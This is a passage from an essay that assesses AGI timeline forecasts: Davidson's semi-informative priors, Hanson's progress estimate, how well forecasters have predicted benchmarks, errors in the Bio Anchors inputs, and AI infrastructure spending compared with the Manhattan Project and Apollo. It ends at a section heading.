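Under the formula, past failures to build AGI lower the chance of success only slightly, though skeptics often argue that AGI must still be far away because researchers have promised it for decades and never delivered. With no failures, the chance of success in 16 years would be 16 ÷ 315, or 5.1 percent. After 64 years of failure, it is 4.2 percent. The drop is small because anyone who thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries has little reason to be surprised by 64 years without it.

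Moving the start time makes little difference either. The chance by 2036 is 4.8 percent if serious attempts began only around 2000, when a very large buyer could first afford a computer roughly as powerful as a human brain. It is about 3 percent if they began in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. The calculation for 5000 BC weights ancient years much less than modern ones because technology improved so slowly then.

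Past failures lower the forecast much more for someone who starts out optimistic. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 2, the 64 failures reduce the chance of success over 16 years from 94 percent to 20 percent. Davidson concludes that these failures are a good reason to reject very confident forecasts of early AGI, but cannot by themselves justify a chance below about 5 percent. A much lower forecast requires either an initial belief that AGI was extremely hard or evidence about AI itself.

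The forecast changes only slowly as the years pass. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance of AGI in the ten years left, by the end of 2036, will be 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6 percent. Most of the fall from 4.2 percent is due to the shorter time remaining, since the chance over a full 16 years from the end of 2026 would still be 4.2 percent.

A more serious problem is that the 2.6 percent would be the same whatever AI had achieved in the meantime. The formula counts 2026 as one more failure, even though 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that AI models now complete software engineering tasks that would take a human professional a full day. Davidson's rules would have stopped counting trials if every AI laboratory had closed in 2021, but they don't distinguish six years of slow progress from six years of rapid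 progress.

Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could adjust. He suggested one adjustment. If current AI systems are clearly too weak for AGI to arrive before the end of 2025, his overall forecast for 2036 falls from 8.0 to 4.6 percent.

Evidence of fast progress should raise the forecast, possibly by a lot. A chance of 2.6 percent is odds of about 1 to 37. If the progress seen by 2026 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not, the odds become 10 to 37, a chance of about 21 percent. The factor of ten is invented, but it shows how easily good evidence about AI could outweigh the assumptions behind the starting estimate. Quoting the 2.6 percent as a forecast without this update leaves out most of what people have learned since 2020.

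### Counting effort instead of years

The calendar year is an odd unit for a crash program because counting by year gives the same weight to a year when a few dozen people work on a problem as to one when thousands do. The simplest correction is to count more trials per year when effort is higher.

The table shows the results of Davidson's formula at different paces, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. The right-hand column shows the results if the faster pace began in 2021 and had not produced AGI by the end of 2026.

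| Trials per year from 2021 | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Same chance, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 5 | 18% | 11% |
| 10 | 31% | 19% |

Ten times as many trials multiply the chance of success by about seven, not ten, because a project can succeed only once. With more trials per year, each year without success is also stronger evidence that success is difficult. At ten trials a year, the six years from 2021 to 2026 would add 60 failures, nearly as many as the previous 64 years did.

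The atomic bomb roughly illustrates how much this correction can change a forecast. Physicists learned of fission at the start of 1939, seven years before the end of 1945. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and one trial a year, the chance of a bomb by the end of 1945 is 7 ÷ 306, or 2.3 percent. With ten trials a year, it is 19 percent. The bomb is a famous success, so this example cannot show that ten is the right number. But a forecaster who counted only years would have been far more surprised by the bomb than one who knew how much effort governments were about to make.

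The hard part is deciding how many trials a given amount of effort counts as. Davidson assumes diminishing returns. In the version of his model that measures effort in researcher-years, each 1 percent increase in total AI research to date has the same chance of producing AGI. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years therefore counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, bases the number of trials on a field's growth rate. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4 percent a year from 1930 to 2014, so a field growing at that rate gets one trial a year. A field growing at 8 percent gets two, and one growing at 12 percent gets three. Judging by the number of published papers, AI research had been growing at about 11 percent a year. That gives it roughly two and a half trials a year, which raises the chance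 of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 percent to about 8 percent.

This definition gives crash programs far fewer trials than the table above does. Suppose a field has been growing at 4 percent a year, so its past research totals about 26 units, where one unit is a year of work by its present staff. It then hires ten times as many people and stays at that size. In the first year, total research rises from 26 units to 36, which counts as about eight trials. In the sixteenth year, it rises from 176 units to 186, which counts as between one and two. Over the whole 16 years, the field gets about 50 trials, compared with 160 at a steady ten a year. If AI research had expanded in this way from 2021, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 12 percent, compared with 31 percent at the steady rate.

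Both figures are for a tenfold increase in staff and differ only in how fast the returns diminish. Davidson defends his choice with evidence that, across many fields, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while the rate of progress has stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence about ordinary research over decades, but weaker evidence about an emergency, when managers can choose which approaches to run side by side.

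### Counting computing power

Davidson also defines trials by the amount of computation used to train the largest AI system so far, which many researchers think has been a main cause of progress. To convert between research and computation, he uses an OpenAI study of image-classification programs. Over seven years, better methods cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total research roughly doubled. A doubling of research therefore seemed to be worth about five doublings of computation, and a 20 percent increase in computation counts as one trial.

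Two other versions use biology. One assumes an even chance that AGI will exist by the time training a single system uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, which Davidson puts at about 10²⁴ operations. The other uses the computation in all the nervous systems that led to humans through evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. These very rough anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, but they give similar chances of AGI by 2036, about 12 and 17 percent. This is because the second version starts counting failures much later, so very few failures lower its estimate. Davidson averages these with the OpenAI-based version and one other, and gets 15 percent.

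| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's overall forecast | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Davidson gives each of the three definitions a 30 percent weight in the overall forecast and puts the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then lowers the weight of any version that gave AGI a high chance of arriving before 2021. He says he chose the initial weights by intuition.

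Measuring effort instead of calendar years makes the central estimate two to four times as high. In a model that uses almost no information about AI, growth in people and computers therefore matters about as much as the choice of reference class. But the low estimates hardly change. A first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000 gives about 2 percent under every definition of a trial, because the number of trials is always small compared with 1,000.

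### The $1 billion assumption

Forecasts that count computation also need a forecast of spending. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used about $4.6 million of computation. Davidson's overall 8 percent estimate assumes that spending on the largest run will reach $1 billion by 2036, while the price of computation falls by a factor of 100. The separate 15 percent figure averages a cautious case, in which spending reaches $100 million, and an aggressive case, in which it reaches $100 billion.

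The cautious case was out of date within about three years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Companies seldom publish the cost of a single run, so it is harder to say when spending passed $1 billion. Davidson notes that spending on the largest runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If it had risen tenfold every two years from $4.6 million in 2020, it would have reached $1 billion by about 2025, eleven years earlier than he assumed. Given how much companies now invest in AI overall, $1 billion for the largest run in 2036 looks far too low.

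Davidson had called the figure conservative because spending might rise faster. AGI would be enormously valuable, he argued, so early signs of success would attract much more money. This makes it hard to treat spending as independent of AI progress. A forecaster who ignores what AI can do will also miss the main reason investors change their minds, just as NASA's planners in 1959 could not include Kennedy's decision in their date for a Moon landing.

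The error has a limited effect on the forecast. A thousandfold increase in spending, from $100 million to $100 billion, raises Davidson's average for the computation versions only from 11 to 20 percent, or about three percentage points for each tenfold increase. Higher spending before 2026 also counts against AGI in this model, because the model counts every training run that did not produce AGI as another failure.

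### Are the trials really equal?

Each research result builds on earlier ones, so research is not a series of separate attempts with the same chance of success. AGI had practically no chance of appearing in 1957, whatever its average chance over the following centuries. Davidson calls his assumption of such attempts unrealistic and gives three replies to the objection.

The simplest adjustment is to start counting later. If AGI was out of reach for the first ten years of AI research, a forecaster can use 1966 as the start time. Davidson concedes that this is crude, because the chance of developing AGI would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero.

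Davidson's second reply is to build a more realistic model. In one version, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own series of trials. In another, researchers must complete the steps in order. Both give very low chances in the early years and higher ones later. When he sets them to give the same 25 percent chance of AGI in the first 100 years, their results soon come close to those of the simple formula. The chance by 2036 is 4.2 percent with one achievement, 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with 100.

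Requiring 100 achievements makes AGI by 2036 more likely in these models because the total probability for the first century stays fixed, so any probability taken from the 1950s and 1960s moves to later decades. The models also use only the fact that at least one achievement was missing in 2020, not how many were missing.

The forecast changes once the forecaster knows how many achievements are missing. In Davidson's example, Laplace's rule gives each achievement a 20 percent chance of completion by 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 20 percent if one achievement is missing, but only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, if three are missing and they are independent. The close agreement between the models therefore depends on the forecaster not knowing how much work is left. The 0.8 percent figure also depends heavily on independence, because if a single advance in method would help with all three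 missing abilities, as has often happened with language models, the chance could be close to 20 percent.

Davidson's third reply is that a forecaster can skip the trials and directly choose a probability distribution over how much time, research or computation AGI will need. He argues that any reasonable distribution with the same starting assumptions would change the result by less than a factor of two, though he calls the argument inconclusive.

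These replies deal fairly well with the shape of the curve. They do less to answer a comment on the forum LessWrong, posted under a copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which objects that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability. Nobody can observe that probability, and it is the number that matters most. But the commenter goes too far in calling the model "useless", because the formula shows how beliefs about difficulty, past failure and effort fit together, and that some popular arguments are weaker than they sound.

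The objection is also stronger for crash programs than for ordinary research, because the model leaves out serial bottlenecks such as the seawater test in the pipe-coating example. Davidson notes that his preferred definition for researchers omits the benefit of spreading work over time. The effort-adjusted forecasts therefore assume that extra people and computers are useful as soon as they arrive.

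### Hanson's estimate of the distance covered

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked in *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012) how much of the gap between AI and human ability had closed in the previous 20 years. For the areas he knew best, he estimated 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with 20 years in the field roughly agreed. At 10 percent every 20 years, closing the rest of the gap would take 180 years, and at 5 percent it would take 380. Hanson concluded more cautiously that AI probably had "at least a century to go" at current rates.

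Unlike Davidson's model, Hanson's method uses evidence about progress. To limit selection bias, he asked people about their field as they had understood it 20 years earlier, because otherwise they might redefine it around whatever had gone well.

The answers he collected over the next five years varied widely. Wendy Hall said computer-assisted training had come less than 1 percent of the way to human ability, while Claire Cardie said 20 percent for language processing. Boi Faltings said computers had passed human ability at his kind of logical puzzle 20 years earlier. Averaging such answers assumes that they measure the same thing, but progress toward human ability has no agreed unit, unlike progress in sequencing the human genome, which had a known number of bases to read.

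The result also depends on which researchers are surveyed. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's arithmetic to a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers. The full set of answers implies human-level AI in 36 years, but the answers from people with at least 20 years in their subfield imply 142 years. These veterans may have known more about the obstacles, or they may have worked in older, slower-moving areas while newcomers joined faster-moving ones.

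Two-thirds of the researchers in that survey said progress was accelerating, which undermines a straight-line forecast, as it did for the Human Genome Project. Suppose AI had covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years, and the pace then doubled immediately and again every five years. The remaining 95 percent would take about 26 years instead of 380. Nobody in 2012 had a good reason to choose that doubling time, but the difference shows how much Hanson's estimate of a century depends on a steady pace.

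In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that the AI boom looks no different, from an outside view, from earlier booms, which faded. Those booms are a sensible reference class for a burst of publicity, but a weaker one for a period in which spending on the largest training runs grew so fast. His estimate of a century held only "at current rates of progress", and such rapid growth in spending changes the effort behind those rates.

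## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress so far?

It is too early to score Davidson's or Hanson's forecasts of AGI, but enough time has passed to check many forecasts of smaller AI results. Most of these forecasts predict AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

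| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results all depended on the same improvement in language models, so they should count as only a little more than one surprise, as with the vaccine forecasts of 2020. Treating them as independent would understate the chance of seeing all four, putting it at about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures. That chance cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely result, which superforecasters put at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent. The experts may have been unlucky, but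 2.3 percent is low enough to suggest that the superforecasters were too confident.

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, because most of the questions were not about AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both hydrogen and AI, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

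Some participants also underestimated how much effort companies would put into AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* lists a tournament question about spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. People who answered less than $40 million argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that faster growth could not last. But GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. These forecasters had assumed a normal level of spending, which was also the assumption behind Thompson's chart that put a COVID-19 vaccine in 2036.

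*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. As in the tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the real scores fell in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible.

### Did the better forecasters extend a trend?

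The tournament's organizers compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the recent trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. A group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still didn't beat the trend rule.

Extending a trend is a kind of outside view whose reference class is the same quantity in earlier years. The tournament result therefore supports the outside view, but only weakly for AI. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. A rule that assumed no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

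Epoch AI reviewed a better test, in which 421 people predicted around the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of that year.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
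| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters did much better on AI than those in the tournament, but their task was easier. They were forecasting only a year ahead, had already seen ChatGPT, and mostly worked in AI. Their FrontierMath forecast is also less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent. Anyone who answered after that already knew of more than half of the year's rise.

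A few dozen people explained their answers. Epoch AI thinks many of them went wrong on Cybench because they called the benchmark hard without extending its trend, and because they expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking. Many did extend a trend for revenue but still fell far short, because they assumed it would double or triple in a year and it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

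A forecaster who extends a trend still has to choose which trend. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 wanted to predict the FrontierMath score a year later. They could add the past year's gain in percentage points, or they could multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor as in the past year, which keeps the forecast below 100 percent. They would also have to decide whether the trend began at 2 percent, the best score in early December 2024, or at o3's 24 percent a few weeks later.

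| Starting score | Same gain in points | Same growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

The actual score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. All four forecasts extend "the trend", but the best would have been very good and the worst would have been poor. Choosing which stretch of time to extrapolate from raises the same reference class problem as choosing which past projects to compare against.

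Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of the 421 forecasters, but her record was mixed. When she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected a FrontierMath score of about 80 percent at the end of 2026, which turned out to be too low.

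In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wanted to retire the term "outside view", published an essay predicting what would happen in each year up to 2026. He discusses it with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The essay correctly predicted training runs costing over $100 million, American limits on chip sales to China, and AI assistants becoming common in 2026. It also predicted a flood of AI propaganda, which mostly did not arrive, and new chip factories, which took longer than expected. Kokotajlo extrapolated the growth in the size of AI models (an outside view), then asked what the obvious next step would be with each new ability (an inside view). He says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. Collier probably would not have revisited the essay if it had got everything wrong, so this example is also selected on the outcome.

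### Who missed by how much

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
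| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Most of the panel: end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
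| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The expert figures for LiveCodeBench Pro come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It reports a score of 33 percent soon after the survey closed, which is lower than the one Todd gives. Even that score matches the median expert's forecast for five years later.

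According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and so has some interest in finding that others underestimated progress. But most of the figures are easy to check, and Todd also reports a personal forecast that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2026.

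Todd's most instructive mistake was to often forecast a number halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the new one. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so the compromise was sensible. Kahneman and Tversky's formula recommends the same kind of compromise. Progress then stayed on the faster trend. A halfway forecast was bound to miss whichever trend held, but by less than a forecast based on the wrong trend.

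### The Riemann hypothesis and the old rate for conjectures

One of Davidson's reference classes was notable mathematical conjectures, each of which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

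This proof alone hardly contradicts the old rate. At 1 in 170 a year, a conjecture stays open for 170 years on average, and the Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167. Testing the rate on a conjecture that someone had just proved would also select on the outcome.

A fairer test uses a list drawn up in advance. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and six were still open at the start of 2026. The old rate gives about a 3.5 percent chance that at least one of the six would be solved within a year, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance that two or more would. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the six, and Todd reports that OpenAI's AI seems to have solved another in September, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. If both count, two were solved in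 2026. But two solutions in any year since 2000 would have attracted attention, and the old rate puts the chance of at least one such year closer to 1 in 75. That is still low, and these problems are probably harder than the typical conjecture behind Davidson's figure.

Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. At the old rate, solving even 200 in a year would require a list of 34,000 open conjectures. The comparison is rough, because many of these problems were surely less notable than those in Davidson's data, but the old rate clearly no longer holds.

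Like the ten-year base rate for vaccines, this rate held only under the usual conditions, in this case human mathematicians working without AI. Very few people predicted this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The old human rate implies a 41 percent chance that at least one of the six would be solved by then, so the experts do not seem to have expected AI to make an enormous difference.

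Todd had put only a 7 percent chance on such a solution by the end of 2027, partly from thinking there was a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. That was a reasonable inside view. Todd's forecast of FrontierMath scores was also too low. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did predict the breakthrough, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

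### Which input was wrong in the Bio Anchors report?

The best-known AGI forecast of the early 2020s was a 2020 report by Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI by comparing it with biological processes, such as the working of a human brain or the whole of animal evolution. She then estimated the growth of "effective compute", which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently the best methods use it. She projected that effective compute would reach the required level in the 2050s.

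In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was about right on how fast spending would rise and computation would get cheaper, but greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they actually became about 200 percent more efficient. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she predicted.

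A simplified calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the largest system of 2020.

| Assumption | Efficiency of methods, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Methods improve as fast as in the study she used | 1.7 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
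| Methods improve as fast as later measured | 3 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
| All inputs as later measured | 3 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting that input removes most of the ten-year difference. Cotra had taken it mainly from the OpenAI study of image-classification programs that Davidson also used. She lowered that study's rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on anything as broad as AGI. The adjustment went the wrong way, but the bigger problem was that her reference class contained essentially this one case, which was not much like what she wanted to predict. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and classifying the images was an easy task.

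Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other. Researchers still disagree about the figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the computation language models need for a given result halves every six to eight months, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says it may fall tenfold or more each year.

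Alexander adds that with corrected numbers, a later model by Davidson that builds on Cotra's predicts AGI in about 2030, but this oversimplifies the correction. In the recalculation, John Crox's 2025 *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the new growth figures alone move the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from Crox's estimate that 2024 AI systems could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to ground in evidence.

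Other critics blame the method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* accepts that a calculation with several rough inputs can work if each is off by a factor of two or so, since some of the errors cancel, but argues that it can't work if the forecaster has no real idea what one of the inputs should be. Its main example is the evolution estimate, in which over 90 percent of the computation took place in nematodes (tiny worms). Alexander's answer is that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one would barely change the date. This supports the date more than the method, because a forecaster cannot count on absurd estimates to cancel out.

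A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, and that if she had used a better figure for methods, she would have changed some other input to keep the date respectable. Alexander replies that only one usable study existed at the time, which left her little room to adjust. The commenter points out that Cotra later moved her forecast to an earlier date, 2040, by changing about five other things. Outsiders can't settle this, but the dispute is a good reason to write down a model's inputs before calculating the date they give.

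All of this evidence tests the report's inputs but not its date, because AGI did not exist when Alexander wrote. When he says that the 2050s no longer seem plausible, he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones. If progress stalled for twenty years, Cotra's date could still turn out to be right despite the bad input.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have mostly erred in the other direction. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four of them as missed:

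- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it to write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad.

One out of five is a poor record, but the site's anonymous editors choose the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Counting hits and misses also gives a forecast that is six months early the same score as one that is decades early. Todd measured how far off the forecasts were, and found that what company leaders promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Someone who had expected the same thing in ten years would have been much further off. Hinton's forecast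 is older and doesn't fit this pattern, since hospitals still employed plenty of radiologists years after the date he gave.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026. They had expected AI to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. AI also sped up software research less than they had expected. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

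AI spread at work more slowly than Altman and Musk promised, which fits the common view that it improves quickly on tests but is adopted slowly. But both adoption and revenue grew faster than Todd's panel forecast, adoption by a little and revenue by a lot. Most of the panel also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026.

### What benchmark errors show about AGI dates

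The people who were best at forecasting benchmarks don't agree about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-run risks, including risks from AI. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because it rests on only 38 questions, few of them about AI. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later.

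One explanation is that two forecasters can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it. A high score on FrontierMath gives someone with that view little reason to expect AGI sooner.

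Suppose a researcher in 2024 thought AGI would have to solve famous open problems in mathematics, which she expected AI to do in 2054, and manage a messy year-long project without help, which she expected in 2060. Her date for AGI was therefore 2060, the later of the two. If AI solves the mathematics problems in 2026 and she doesn't change her forecast for long projects, her date for AGI is still 2060. She should move it earlier only if she thinks that whatever made her mathematics forecast too late also made her forecast for long projects too late.

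Forecasters may also be underestimating progress in other kinds of work, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together and most of the large errors came from underestimating the same general improvement in AI models. But mathematics and programming have clear tests of success and quick feedback, two features that helped earlier crash programs, and many other kinds of work have neither. The benchmark record is good evidence against AGI forecasts that assumed slow progress in mathematics or programming, but much weaker evidence against forecasts that were late for other reasons.

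One tournament question came closer to AGI itself, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' answers converged during the tournament, while the experts' answers spread out to about three times their original range. The superforecasters' agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be, because they also gave the olympiad medal a 2.3 percent chance.

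## Is the present AI build-out a crash program?

The forecasters who underestimated AI's progress also underestimated how much companies would spend on it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year, up from the about $640 billion they first estimated in January. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

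If the present AI build-out is a crash program, forecasts that use base rates from ordinary research could predict AGI much later than it actually arrives. But a project can have a large budget without being a crash program, as the Sydney Opera House did.

### The size of the effort

Popular comparisons usually use total spending. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of investment in AI since 2013 with about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250 billion to $300 billion for Apollo, after adjusting for inflation. The AI total is about 44 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but it is worldwide and covers more than a decade, and the American economy is far larger than it was in 1945.

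A fairer comparison is each effort's annual spending as a share of the economy. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) and NASA's peak during Apollo at 0.8 percent. The Congressional Research Service's lower figure for Apollo, 0.4 percent, leaves out the rest of NASA. The most quoted figure for AI comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

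That 1.4 percent includes ordinary servers and office computers of the kind companies bought before the AI boom. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates the AI part at about 0.8 percent by counting data center construction, networking equipment, and computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend.

| Effort | Share of US GDP | What the figure covers |
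|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | The whole project |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | Apollo only |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year | 0.8% | The whole agency |
| AI infrastructure, early 2026 | 0.8% | Private investment inside the United States |
| All computing infrastructure, early 2026 | 1.4% | The same, plus ordinary computing |

In early 2026, AI investment took about the same share of the economy as NASA did at its height, and it has grown since. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies spent nearly 60 percent more in the third quarter than in the first. If AI investment inside the United States rose at the same rate, its share of GDP is now around 1.2 or 1.3 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI. About a third of Amazon's spending that quarter was outside its cloud business.

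The AI figures also leave out researchers' pay and electricity, whereas the figures for the older programs cover nearly everything. But most of the hardware isn't used to pursue AGI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, to companies renting cloud computers, and to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Even the leading developers use part of their share to answer customers' questions.

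No single AI laboratory spends nearly as large a share of US GDP as the Manhattan Project did. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is about 0.16 percent of US GDP and includes the cost of running ChatGPT.

### Does it fit the definition?

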